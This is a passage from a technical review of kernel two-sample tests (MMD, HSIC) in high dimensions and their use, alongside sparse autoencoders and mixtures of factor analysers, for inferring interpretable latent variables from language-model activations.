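| One coordinate's variance rises from 1 to 4 | $6.1\times10^{-8}$ | 0.005 |
| Every coordinate becomes sparse, as in the example above | $3.3\times10^{-7}$ | 0.02 |

The last row is the most worrying for interpretability. A histogram of any single coordinate would immediately show that it is zero 99% of the time, but the MMD would need about 40,000 samples from each distribution for the signal to equal even one standard error.

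Ramdas and colleagues prove that in high dimensions the Gaussian kernel matches the power of specialised tests for differences in means, where *power* is the chance of detecting a real difference. They also prove that its power does not depend on the length scale above the median choice. The linear approximation suggests that this is because a longer length scale shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor. For $n$ samples from each of two distributions with covariance close to the identity, the signal-to-noise ratio therefore stays at $n\lVert m_P-m_Q\rVert^2/\sqrt{8d}$.

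Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, show what the MMD can detect as the dimension $d$ and the total sample size $N$ grow together. If $N$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt d$, the MMD detects mainly differences in means and in total variance. If $N$ grows faster than that but more slowly than $d^{3/2}$, it also detects differences in the full covariance matrix, and below $d^{7/2}$ it is limited to the first four moments. For $d = 4{,}096$, these three powers of $d$ equal 64, about 262,000 and about 4.4 trillion. They are growth rates, not exact thresholds, but a batch of 1,000 is well inside the range where the MMD detects only differences in means and covariances. The theory covers Gaussian, Laplace and rational quadratic kernels, so switching among them does not avoid the limit.

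Kernel tests can lose power as dimension grows, even though the error in estimating the MMD does not grow. For years, many readers took the stable error to mean that these tests work well in high dimensions. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) explain that the MMD itself shrinks toward zero while the error stays the same size. Some earlier simulations had also shifted the mean of every coordinate, which makes the problem easier as coordinates are added. Reddi and colleagues instead held the KL divergence between the two distributions constant, and power fell with dimension at every length scale they tried, for changes in both mean and variance.

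By that measure, the variance change in the table is larger than the mean shift (0.81 nats versus 0.50), but its signal is about a thousand times weaker.

Training can pick up a weaker signal than a single test can, because it averages gradients over thousands of batches. This is probably how SIGReg could correct an X-shaped dependence in two of 1,024 dimensions. But a reconstruction or pair term in the loss can easily outweigh such a faint gradient.

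### Setting the length scale

Klindt and colleagues kept the length scale of a Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2)$, fixed while increasing the number of latent variables. They used the kernel to score similarity in InfoNCE, an objective that trains an encoder to pick out each code's true partner from the other codes in a batch. The table gives the share of the true variables' variance that a linear readout explained.

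| Latent variables | From the codes | From the raw observations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.99988 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 128 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 1,024 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 4,096 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

With 64 or more variables, the trained encoder was worse than no encoder. Klindt and colleagues attribute this to the kernel, because the loss had fallen to zero and left no gradient. With 64 codes of variance 1, two unrelated codes have a squared distance of about 128 and a similarity of $3\times10^{-56}$. A true partner, at the correlation of 0.95 they used, has a similarity of about 0.002. This is so much larger that the loss is zero to machine precision, whether or not the codes are a linear function of the true variables. Klindt and colleagues expect that tuning the width for each dimension would restore performance, but they did not test this.

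The median heuristic prevents this failure if $\gamma$ in the kernel $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2)$ is the inverse of the median squared distance, which is the usual rule. Gruber and colleagues instead describe setting $\gamma$ to the inverse of the median *distance*. For standard normal vectors in 4,096 dimensions, their version would give a typical similarity of $e^{-90.5}$, or about $5\times10^{-40}$.

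A similar mismatch seems to cause a well-known failure of the median heuristic. Reddi and colleagues found that with a Laplace kernel and Laplace-distributed data, the heuristic made the MMD shrink exponentially with the dimension. Their derivation uses a kernel based on the sum of absolute coordinate differences, which grows in proportion to $d$, but sets the length scale from Euclidean distances, which grow only as $\sqrt d$. The length scale they found to be best was proportional to $d$, as the median of the summed absolute differences would be.

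Even a correct median is not the best length scale for every purpose. For the variance change in the earlier table, shortening the length scale from 90 to about 9 raises the signal sixtyfold, from 0.005 to its maximum of 0.3 standard errors. At shorter length scales, a few unusually close pairs dominate the averages and make them too noisy.

The length scale also has to suit the encoder's codes, which may grow or shrink during training. Zimmermann and colleagues standardised the targets of their pair loss partly to make training less sensitive to the length scale. One can also recompute the median periodically, although this changes the loss independently of the encoder's progress.

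### Unequal variances and outlier coordinates

Unlike standard normal vectors, real activations usually have their variance concentrated in some directions, so their effective dimension is smaller than the number of coordinates. For Gaussian data, the standard deviation of the squared distance divided by its mean is $\sqrt{2/\mathrm{PR}}$, where PR is the participation ratio of the covariance matrix. A PR of 4,096 gives the 2.2% found above, while a PR of 50 gives 20%. Yan and Zhang's theory assumes that no direction's variance grows with the dimension, so it may be too pessimistic for activations. Measuring the spread of distances on a few thousand recorded vectors takes seconds and shows how serious the problem is at a given layer.

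A wide spread of distances can also be misleading. In many transformer language models, a few coordinates take values tens or hundreds of times larger than the rest. Suppose one coordinate out of 4,096 has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. That coordinate contributes 20,000 to the average squared distance, and all the others together contribute 8,190. The participation ratio is about 2, and distances vary widely only because the kernel mostly compares activations on that one coordinate. The median heuristic makes this worse by adapting the length scale to that coordinate.

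If a large coordinate is nearly constant, it cancels from every distance and does no harm to a Gaussian kernel, but it does affect a polynomial kernel. With a constant value of 100 in one coordinate, $(\langle x,y\rangle+1)^2$ becomes almost linear in the remaining coordinates, so in practice it no longer compares their variances.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes most of the problem. It works less well when the large values occur only at certain tokens, such as the first token of a text. The standard deviation then reflects those few tokens, and dividing by it shrinks the coordinate's values at all other tokens. Excluding such tokens before computing the standard deviations is safer.

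### Reducing the dimension first

The most direct remedy is to apply the kernel to fewer coordinates. Suppose a researcher keeps 50 of the 4,096 coordinates, including the one whose variance rises from 1 to 4. With 1,000 samples and the median length scale, the signal increases from 0.005 standard errors to about 3. Keeping only ten coordinates increases it to about 25.

In practice, one would keep the leading principal components, the directions of greatest variance. Finding them for 4,096 coordinates takes little compute. But a property of interest may lie in a direction of low variance and be lost before the kernel is applied. Comparing a linear probe's accuracy before and after the reduction reveals such a loss, but only for labelled properties.

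Whitening should come after dimensionality reduction. Whitening all 4,096 directions gives low-variance noise directions the same weight as high-variance directions and raises the participation ratio to 4,096, the worst case. It also requires more samples than dimensions, because otherwise some directions have zero estimated variance and can't be rescaled.

Another option is to apply a kernel to each coordinate separately and add the results. In the sparse example, a Gaussian kernel with length scale 1 gives a squared MMD of 0.157 on a single coordinate, or about 200 standard errors. This takes no more computation than the full kernel, but it ignores all dependence between coordinates.

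One compromise is to group related coordinates and score each group separately. Gruber and colleagues measured the dependence between every pair of pixels in photographs of faces and obtained five clusters, which corresponded to regions such as the head and the background. They replaced the MMD with the cosine similarity of the mean embeddings, which splits into a product over independent clusters. Scoring each cluster separately showed which regions degraded most when an image generator's training collapsed. Unlike pixels, however, the coordinates of an activation often have no natural meaning. If the sparse variables lie along unknown directions, no grouping of coordinates will isolate them.

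### Changing the shape of the kernel

Summing Gaussian kernels with several length scales, as Fruytier and colleagues did, protects against a length scale that is wrong by a small factor. It adds almost no computation, since the distances need computing only once. But in 4,096 dimensions, kernels with length scales near the median distance are all nearly linear functions of distance over the range that occurs, so their sum is too.

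Adding a much shorter length scale does not help either. At a length scale of 9, which suited the variance change, a typical similarity is around $10^{-22}$, so the kernels with longer length scales dominate the sum. One would have to divide each kernel's estimate by its standard error before adding the estimates.

Heavy-tailed kernels are less sensitive to a badly chosen length scale. Even with $C=1$, the inverse multiquadratic kernel $C/(C+\lVert x-y\rVert^2)$ gives a typical pair a similarity of about 0.0001, compared with $10^{-1779}$ for the Gaussian kernel. With $C=8192$, the similarity is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.006. The gradients don't vanish, but the distances are as concentrated as before. An inverse multiquadratic kernel gave the best result in Zimmermann and colleagues' Imagenette tests, but it beat a Gaussian kernel used in the same way by only 0.59 percentage points.

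### Slicing

Slicing means comparing random one-dimensional projections, as SIGReg does. Averaging over all directions is equivalent to using the single kernel $\kappa_d$, which has a simple form when $d$ is large. Let $r=\lVert x-y\rVert$ and $g=1/(2\ell^2)$, so that the kernel on a projection is $\exp(-g(a^\top(x-y))^2)$ for a random unit vector $a$.

1. By symmetry, $a^\top(x-y)$ has the same distribution as $r a_1$, where $a_1$ is the first coordinate of $a$.
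2. When $d$ is large, $a_1$ is close to normal with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, so $r a_1$ behaves like $ru/\sqrt d$ for a standard normal $u$.
3. For a standard normal $u$ and any $c\ge0$, the average of $e^{-cu^2}$ is $(1+2c)^{-1/2}$.

Setting $c=gr^2/d$ gives

$$\kappa_d(x,y)\approx\left(1+\frac{2gr^2}{d}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

Zimmermann and colleagues use $4/(2d-3)$ instead of $2/d$. It is slightly more accurate, and earlier work had found it reliable from about 20 dimensions up.

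With $\ell=1$ and $d=4096$, two standard normal vectors have a similarity of $1/\sqrt3\approx0.577$. Dividing by $d$ makes the effective length scale grow with $\sqrt d$, so slicing needs no tuning to avoid the underflow that ruined InfoNCE.

SIGReg's formula is a rational quadratic kernel, one of the families that Yan and Zhang's theory covers, so SIGReg does not avoid the loss of power in high dimensions. With thousands of codes and an ordinary batch size, it should constrain mainly means and covariances. This is consistent with Klindt and colleagues' scaling tests, in which SIGReg and VICReg gave nearly identical results up to 2,048 variables.

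There is also a geometric explanation. Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1984 that, under mild conditions, most one-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are nearly Gaussian. A projection sums thousands of coordinates with small weights, so by the central limit theorem it can be nearly Gaussian even when the individual coordinates are not. If all 4,096 coordinates are independent and sparse, as in the earlier example, each has a kurtosis (standardised fourth moment) of 100. A random projection has a kurtosis of about 3.07, and its difference from the Gaussian value of 3 is smaller than the sampling error of 0.15 with 1,000 samples. Random projections can therefore obscure the sparse structure that a sparse autoencoder is meant to recover.

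Slicing takes less computation than the exact kernel for large batches, but Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the saving disappears if the batch is no larger than the number of directions. Adding directions also cannot make up for too few samples. When Klindt and colleagues' encoder failed with 4,096 variables and batches of 256, using four times as many directions had no effect, but increasing the batch size to 1,024 let the encoder recover the variables. They attribute the failure to the batch being smaller than the dimension, which is too few samples to estimate a full covariance matrix. But the batches of 1,024 were also smaller than the dimension, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

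### Random features and learned kernels

Random features replace the kernel with an explicit list of random cosines, so computation grows linearly with the number of samples. This makes very large batches practical, which helps because sample size limits power. However, each cosine depends on a single random projection, so the features share the weakness of slicing. If the list stays fixed throughout training, the encoder can also learn to match only those features, so it is better to draw new ones regularly. Other shortcuts discard comparisons between samples. Ramdas and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of samples, this reduces power, and the full quadratic estimate detects differences that linear-time versions miss.

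A *learned kernel* applies an ordinary kernel to features from a neural network, $k(\phi(x),\phi(y))$. It is the only remedy here that can search for the directions in which two distributions differ. Training $\phi$ to make the MMD large relative to its standard error could find sparse variables along directions not known in advance.

A flexible learned $\phi$ will find differences between two samples from the same distribution, so the final comparison must use data not used to train it. If $\phi$ and the encoder train against each other, the method becomes adversarial again, with the instability that a fixed kernel was supposed to avoid. If $\phi$ discards information, the kernel is no longer characteristic. A $\phi$ trained in advance on another task, such as image classification, avoids adversarial training but misses information that the task did not require.

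### Comparing codes and comparing activations

An MMD penalty on an autoencoder's codes becomes weak only when the codes have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and they usually have ten to a hundred. With ten dimensions, the standard deviation of the squared distance between codes is 45% of its mean, and a Gaussian kernel with the median length scale easily detects a change in the variance of one dimension.

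Several other methods apply a kernel to the activations themselves. The interventional objective compares generated and real observations. In the genetics experiment, the kernel compared cells on 5,000 genes. On activations, this objective could match the means and covariances but get everything else wrong. The same limit applies to the check on simulated activations, where a small MMD might mean only that the simulator has the right covariance.

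Tests of independence degrade in the same way. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) shows that a test based on distance correlation, a close relative of HSIC, has no useful power in high dimensions when two vectors depend on each other nonlinearly but their coordinates are uncorrelated. Such a test could miss relationships like $y=x^2$ between two raw activation vectors, although HSIC easily detects them in one dimension. To test whether two views are independent given $z$, it is therefore better to compare low-dimensional summaries of the views.

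High dimensionality also affects kernel regression from activations to latent variables. Yan and Zhang relate their results to El Karoui's 2010 finding that nonlinear kernels become nearly linear as dimension and sample size grow together. A conditional mean embedding fitted to raw activations may then do little more than a linear probe, which is faster to train. The natural alternative is to apply the kernel to learned features of the activations.

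A researcher can measure a kernel's power at a given layer by introducing a known difference into the data. She splits the recorded activations into two random halves, alters one of them, for instance by doubling the spread along one direction, and computes the MMD between them. She then pools the halves, shuffles them and recomputes the MMD on a new split, several hundred times. If the original value is not clearly larger than the shuffled ones, the kernel cannot detect a change of that size with that many samples, so a small MMD between two real datasets does not rule out such a change.

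## What has been shown on language-model activations

No published study seems to have used a kernel objective to infer interpretable variables from a language model's activations. The kernel results so far come from synthetic data, images, gene measurements and a simulated robot arm. Researchers have computed kernel distances on language-model representations for other purposes. They have also fitted other latent-variable models to activations, and a kernel method would have to do at least as well as those models.

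The closest work to a direct test is the text autoencoder in *Towards Faster Language Model Inference Using Mixture-of-Experts Flow Matching* (2026). Its loss combines a reconstruction term with an MMD penalty, borrowed from the Wasserstein autoencoder, that pushes the distribution of codes toward a Gaussian. A second network then learns to generate the codes to speed up text generation, which doesn't require the codes to be interpretable.

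### Kernel distances on model representations

*MMD-Flagger* (Mitsuzawa and Garreau, 2025) uses the MMD to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. It takes a model's answer under its usual settings and samples five more answers at each of ten temperatures (a higher temperature makes the choice of words more random). At each temperature, it computes the squared MMD between the features of the usual answer and those of the sampled answers. If this value dips sharply and then rises again as the temperature increases, it flags the usual answer as suspect. The features can be activations from a middle layer, word embeddings or summaries of the model's attention.

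The method was tested on three small models with a multilingual benchmark and scored by AUC, the chance that a hallucinated answer ranks above a correct one (0.5 for guessing). A combination of several features reached 0.754 on Gemma-3-4B and 0.624 on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.516 on Llama-3.2-3B. With middle-layer activations alone, no version scored above 0.569. This is not surprising, because five samples per temperature are very few for vectors with thousands of coordinates. With a Gaussian kernel, 8 of the 21 results were exactly 0.500, which suggests that every answer received the same score. A badly matched length scale could cause that.

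A more successful use is in training. A *diffusion language model* writes text by refining a masked or noisy sequence, and can fill in several tokens at each step. In *Representation-Space MMD for Diffusion Language Models*, Drobyshevskiy, Sudakov and colleagues (2026) run generated and reference texts through a frozen pretrained model, record its activations at each token, and train the generator to reduce the MMD between the two sets. They leave out pairs of tokens from the same text when comparing generated texts with each other, because those tokens are dependent. Other MMD estimates from token activations should exclude such pairs for the same reason.

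They trained 16-billion-parameter models this way for 400 steps, which took 13 minutes on eight H100 processors for the mathematics model. That model produced 10–17% more tokens per step on four mathematics benchmarks, with similar or higher accuracy. A coding model improved from 83.5% to 85.9% on one benchmark and from 79.2% to 83.0% on another.

Their method doesn't infer latent variables, but their comparison of kernels is still relevant. On school mathematics problems, a Gaussian kernel on individual tokens gave a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than a linear kernel, which matches only the means of the features. The advantage was large for models that work on discrete tokens and modest for those that work on continuous codes. A Gaussian kernel can behave almost like a linear one in thousands of dimensions, so this is encouraging evidence that training on real activations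 can exploit more than the means. It isn't conclusive, because the advantage could also come from the Gaussian kernel limiting the influence of a few extreme tokens.

### Sparse autoencoders and superposition

Most unsupervised work on activations uses *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs). *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

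Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are directions in activation space and together form the *dictionary*. The dictionary has far more columns than an activation has coordinates, and training adds a sparsity penalty to the reconstruction error so that each activation uses only a few columns. A *Top-K* SAE keeps only the $K$ largest codes instead of using a penalty.

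There are so many codes because of *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving the features directions that are not perpendicular. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) traces the idea to a 2022 paper by Elhage and coauthors, and proves bounds on how well a simple autoencoder can reconstruct sparse inputs using superposition.

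Superposition depends on sparsity, as an example with three features in a plane shows. The features have unit directions 120° apart, so the inner product of any two directions is −0.5. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, the inner products of the activation with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU recovers the feature exactly. If two are active, each with strength 1, the ReLU outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right features but halves their strength. If all three are active with strength 1, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no feature is active.

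*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses results from *compressed sensing*, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to estimate how many dimensions an activation needs for its features to be recoverable. With a million possible features and 100 active at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096, so it could hold all these features in a form that no linear probe can fully read. These estimates assume that unknown constants equal 1. In the paper's simulations, recovery began at about twice the number of dimensions given by the nonlinear formula, which here would mean 1,840, still well below 4,096.

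### The SAE as a variational autoencoder

An SAE is usually presented as a practical recipe, but it also has an implicit probabilistic model. Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson, in *Analytically Learning Variational Auto-Encoders*, prove this for an SAE with an *L1 penalty*, which is proportional to the sum of the codes. Let $e(x)$ be the SAE's $M$ codes, none of them negative. The loss for one activation is

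$$\lVert x-\hat x(e(x))\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j e_j(x).$$

Now take a variational autoencoder with these assumptions:

- the approximate posterior is a single point, $e(x)$;
- given the codes $z$, the activation is $\hat x(z)$ plus normal noise of variance $\rho$ in each of its $n$ coordinates;
- the codes are independent under the prior, each with the exponential density $\mu e^{-\mu z_j}$.

(The paper calls $\rho$ a standard deviation and $\mu$ a mean, but its formulas use them as a variance and a rate.)

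The variational loss is the KL divergence from the posterior to the prior, minus the average log-likelihood. For an exact point the KL divergence is infinite, so imagine a very narrow posterior with the same fixed width for every input. The divergence is then $-\log p(e(x))$ plus a constant, and for the exponential prior

$$-\log\prod_j\mu e^{-\mu e_j(x)}=\mu\sum_j e_j(x)-M\log\mu .$$

The normal noise contributes

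$$-\log p(x\mid e(x))=\frac{1}{2\rho}\lVert x-\hat x(e(x))\rVert^2+\frac n2\log(2\pi\rho).$$

Adding the two gives

$$\frac{1}{2\rho}\Big[\lVert x-\hat x(e(x))\rVert^2+2\mu\rho\sum_j e_j(x)\Big]+\text{constant},$$

which is the SAE loss with $\lambda=2\mu\rho$, up to a scale and a constant. If the prior mean of each code is 0.5 (so $\mu=2$) and the noise variance is 0.01, then $\lambda$ is 0.04.

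An L1 penalty corresponds to a prior under which the codes are independent. Other sparsity penalties also correspond to priors, provided the prior's density has a finite integral, but the codes are independent only if the penalty is a sum of separate terms for each code.

An exponential variable is never exactly zero, so draws from this prior are not sparse, and the zeros in the codes come from the fitting. Suppose the dictionary has a single direction of length 1 and the activation has strength $a$ along it. The loss is smallest when the code is $a-\lambda/2$, or 0 if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. The pooled codes of a trained SAE are mostly zeros, so their distribution is very different from the assumed prior. The L1 penalty cannot correct this mismatch because it acts on each activation separately. An MMD penalty toward the same exponential prior would correct it by making the codes less sparse.

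Variational versions of the SAE have had limited success. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the KL penalty on a Top-K SAE reduces to a penalty on the squared codes when the variance is fixed. Sampling the codes, as a variational autoencoder normally does, destroys reconstruction because the noise changes which codes are among the $K$ largest. An ordinary variational autoencoder can also produce sparse codes, but it switches off the same dimensions for every input, whereas an SAE can use different dimensions for different inputs (*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, 2025). An MMD penalty avoids the sampling problem because it works with a deterministic encoder.

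### Where sparse autoencoders fall short

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether SAEs still work on new combinations of familiar features. For example, the training texts might be hostile and formal, or formal and legal, but never hostile and legal. Every hostile text is then formal, so a classifier for hostility may partly rely on formality and fail on hostile legal texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues simulated this by using a random linear map to project sparse variables into fewer dimensions, then testing on combinations withheld from training.

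SAE codes gave no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the raw activations, mainly because many directions in the learned dictionary were substantially wrong. Replacing the SAE's encoder with an algorithm that solves separately for each input's sparse codes barely helped. With the true dictionary, the same algorithm predicted the label with about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, for up to 10,000 variables.

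A classical method that alternates between solving for codes and updating the dictionary did better with up to 500 variables, reaching 92% compared with the probe's 83%. With 5,000 variables, its directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones. More data helped this method but not the SAEs.

On Gemma-2-2B activations, probes on the classical method's codes averaged 95.8% over eight text-classification tasks, compared with 94.6% for a Top-K SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. These tasks did not test new combinations of concepts, because no public natural-language benchmark holds out known combinations. The failure on new combinations has therefore been shown only on simulated data.

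Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a reason to expect trouble even with a perfect dictionary. They model the activation on a reasoning text as

$$h=a\,v_1+b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is Gaussian variation spread evenly over $m$ other perpendicular directions, with total variance 1. With an L1 penalty, each code shrinks by $\lambda/2$ and becomes zero if it was smaller than that. The cue is one large number and survives. The rest consists of many numbers of typical size $b/\sqrt m$, which fall below the threshold as $m$ grows.

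For $a=b=1$ and $\lambda=0.2$, the cue's code is 0.9. The other codes retain 15% of the variation's energy when $m=100$ and 0.04% when $m=900$. Ma and colleagues prove that this energy falls exponentially in $m\lambda^2$, with an analogous result for Top-K. An SAE may therefore represent reasoning by the words that accompany it.

Their experiments are consistent with this. In each setting, they took the 100 SAE features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text, and inserted a few of the tokens that most activate each feature into the ordinary text. This significantly raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features. They then gave 248 of the remaining features to another language model, which wrote non-reasoning texts that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning texts that did not activate it. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. The test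 is severe, since a model given ten rounds of attempts could probably find exceptions to most useful detectors. The experiments also do not settle whether reasoning is spread across many features.

### Mixtures of factor analysers

Gaussian variation spread over several directions is exactly what factor analysis represents well. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions and fit a separate factor analysis in each:

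$$x=\mu_k+W_kz_k+\varepsilon .$$

Here $k$ is the region, $\mu_k$ its centre, $z_k$ a standard normal vector of ten factors and $\varepsilon$ independent noise. The density of $x$ has a formula, so training maximises the likelihood directly. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each region, and the posterior mean of the factors is a linear function of $x$, so there is no need to train an encoder.

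Twelve of these mixtures were fitted to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, at two layers of each model. Each mixture had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and was fitted to 100 million activations. Some regions are narrow. For example, one contains uses of the word "National", and its factors separate sports leagues from government commissions. Other regions cover a broad theme such as film genres.

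One comparison of interpretability split 50 activations into parts and measured the share of total length that came from parts with a clear meaning. The average was 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for public sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The gap is partly an artefact of the method. A mixture has only two parts to label, the centre and the offset from it, while an SAE has many. The criteria for a clear meaning also differed: an SAE feature qualified if its published description fitted the context, and an offset qualified if the activation's nearest neighbours in the region shared a concept that the farthest points lacked.

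Interventions give firmer evidence. The table shows accuracy on a benchmark that tests whether changing part of an activation changes one specific variable in the model's computation. Each cell gives Gemma's score, then Llama's. DAS is a supervised method.

| Variable | SAE | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7; 70.6 | 85.7; 81.6 | 84.2; 81.1 |
| Language | 58.9; 56.8 | 64.0; 67.3 | 69.7; 69.1 |
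| Country | 56.1; 57.6 | 60.0; 62.8 | 67.7; 64.1 |
| Position of the answer | 64.9; 65.6 | 80.2; 70.5 | 92.0; 91.7 |

The mixtures beat the SAEs throughout, though they were trained on the benchmark's own training texts, which may have helped. Plain principal components scored higher still on answer position in Llama, at 74.3. In Gemma, using only the region centres barely changed the geographical scores but cut the answer-position score from 80 to 39, so the factors within a region matter for some variables. Shafran and colleagues also steered the models' text by moving activations toward a region's centre. The median score for fluent text that matched the concept was about twice that of SAE features on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at Llama's earlier layer.

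The factor-rotation problem remains within each region, so Shafran and colleagues interpret the ten-dimensional subspace as a whole and not its individual axes.

### Latent variables for whole sentences

*UniCog* describes sentences instead of single activations. It has 14,336 codes and keeps the 512 largest for each sentence. The encoder and decoder are both based on the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B and are trained on about 860,000 worked mathematics solutions, with a variational loss and a Gaussian prior. The encoder's input is text that a model wrote, so the method works even for GPT-4o, whose activations are not public. However, the codes describe how the encoder represents GPT-4o's text, so they are weak evidence about GPT-4o's own activations.

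Solutions to mathematics problems rewritten in any two of eight ways shared 82–97% of their active codes. The overlap with general text was 53%, and the overlap expected by chance was 3.6%. Codes were 1.1 to 2 times stronger in wrong solutions than in right ones. Sampling several solutions and giving more weight to those with weaker codes raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 46.0% to 53.5%, while a majority vote reached 49.2% and the best rival method 51.4%.

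The codes carry useful information, but it isn't known whether each has a single meaning. The paper reports no standard measure of disentanglement, because no dataset has labels for the abilities behind each step of a solution. The Gaussian prior also fits the codes poorly, because 96% of them are zero after selection, and a Gaussian wouldn't produce that.

### What superposition does to each model

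The methods disagree about what the latent variables are like:

| | SAE with an L1 penalty | Mixture of factor analysers | Related pairs with a Gaussian target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent variables | more than the activation has coordinates | one region and ten factors | as many as there are codes |
| Distribution | independent, few active at once | Gaussian within a region | Gaussian |
| Decoder | linear | linear within a region | any function that loses no information |
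| Remaining ambiguity, at best | order and scale | rotation within a region | rotation |

Superposition makes an SAE's task harder, but still possible in principle. Infinitely many code vectors reconstruct the same activation, and the SAE uses sparsity to choose one. This works if the dictionary maps different sparse codes to distinct activations, which random directions do with high probability given enough dimensions. The SAE also has to learn the dictionary from data, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that it failed at this step.

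Superposition violates the assumptions of the theorem about related pairs. If a million latent variables are Gaussian, a linear map to 4,096 coordinates sends many latent vectors to the same activation. If the variables are sparse, the activation may still determine them, but then they are not Gaussian.

A Gaussian target also favors the wrong codes when the true variables are sparse. With a Gaussian kernel of length scale 1, a code equal to the sparse variable used earlier (0 for 99% of tokens, otherwise 10 or −10) has a squared MMD of 0.157 from a standard normal. A code that adds up 100 such variables and divides by 10 has a squared MMD of only about 0.0017, because sums of many independent variables are nearly Gaussian. If all the variables change at the same rate, the two codes have the same pair loss, so the objective is lower for the code that mixes 100 variables.

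A related effect appears in *world models*, networks that learn to predict an environment. In *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), SIGReg spread the variance of the codes over many principal components. Probes could still recover the state of the environment, but the codes were harder to interpret than those from the paper's own method. Text adds another difficulty because a passage can continue in many ways. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* points out that SIGReg stops an encoder from merging the codes of different continuations, but that averaging those codes is then the only way to represent the continuations together.

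*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives a model in which activations are approximately linear mixtures of the log-probabilities of discrete concepts, given the text so far. For example, the log-probability that a passage is French is about 0 when the probability is 0.999 and −6.9 when it is 0.001, so this variable would form two clusters in a corpus that is half French and half English. Sparse and Gaussian variables may therefore both be the wrong choice, and an MMD penalty could use a two-cluster distribution as its target instead.

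### Adding a kernel penalty to a sparse autoencoder

Unlike an L1 penalty, an MMD penalty could set how often each code is active and which codes are active together. A suitable target distribution would make each code zero most of the time and exponentially distributed otherwise. It could also include correlations between codes if the researcher knew them.

The extra computation is manageable. For an SAE with 32,768 codes, 64 of them active at a time, and activations with 4,096 coordinates, encoding and decoding a batch of 1,000 takes about 270 billion multiplications. Comparing the batch's code vectors with each other and with draws from the prior adds about 66 billion, or a quarter, and less if the program skips the zeros.

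The shortage of data is much more serious. If all codes are equally common, each is active for one token in 512, so a batch contains about two examples of each. Two random tokens share an active code only about 12% of the time. When they share none, the distance between their code vectors depends only on the vectors' lengths, so a kernel on the whole vector provides almost no information about which codes occur together.

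There are also 537 million pairs of codes. If two codes are independent, both are active for one token in 262,144, or about once in 262 batches. In 100 million activations, the number used for each mixture of factor analysers, both would be active about 380 times. That is enough to measure how often two codes occur together over a dataset, but a penalty computed on one batch cannot control that frequency.

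Applying the kernel to a few chosen codes is more practical. For example, a researcher could penalise the HSIC between a supposed reasoning code and the presence of the word "wait", to stop the code from tracking that word. This involves only two numbers per text, so high dimensionality is not an obstacle. *H-SPLID* (2025) uses a similar HSIC penalty, though not in a language model, to remove redundant information about the input from the part of a network's latent space that matters for its task.

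But "wait" is more common in reasoning texts, so on unbalanced data this penalty would also apply to a code that tracked reasoning perfectly. The researcher would first have to balance the data, for instance by inserting "wait" into non-reasoning texts until it was as common there as in reasoning texts.

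## Checking that the inferred variables are real

An encoder can have a low loss on activations even if its codes are not the variables a researcher wanted. Several checks can reveal this. It makes sense to start with the ones that take the least work, because codes that don't match even their target distribution are rarely worth testing in a causal experiment.

### Matching the distribution on held-out data

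A low MMD in training may only mean that the kernel was too weak to detect differences between the distributions. To check for this, one can repeat the comparison on activations from held-out documents, with another length scale or a separate kernel on each code.

Training a classifier gives a more thorough test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, label one sample 0 and the other 1, combine and shuffle the samples, train a classifier on part of the data and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are equal, no classifier can beat 50% except by chance, and its accuracy on $n$ test points is roughly normal with mean 1/2 and variance $1/(4n)$. For 2,000 test points the standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points, so an accuracy above 51.8% is evidence of a difference at the usual 5% level.

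A classifier can detect a difference between distributions that the MMD misses. When the variance of one coordinate out of 4,096 rose from 1 to 4, the MMD moved by only 0.005 standard errors with 1,000 samples from each distribution. The best classifier for this change checks whether that coordinate is larger than 1.36 in absolute value, and it is right 66% of the time, which is 14 standard errors above chance with the same number of test points. However, a classifier has to learn from its training data which coordinate changed, and a linear classifier can't do this because the means are equal.

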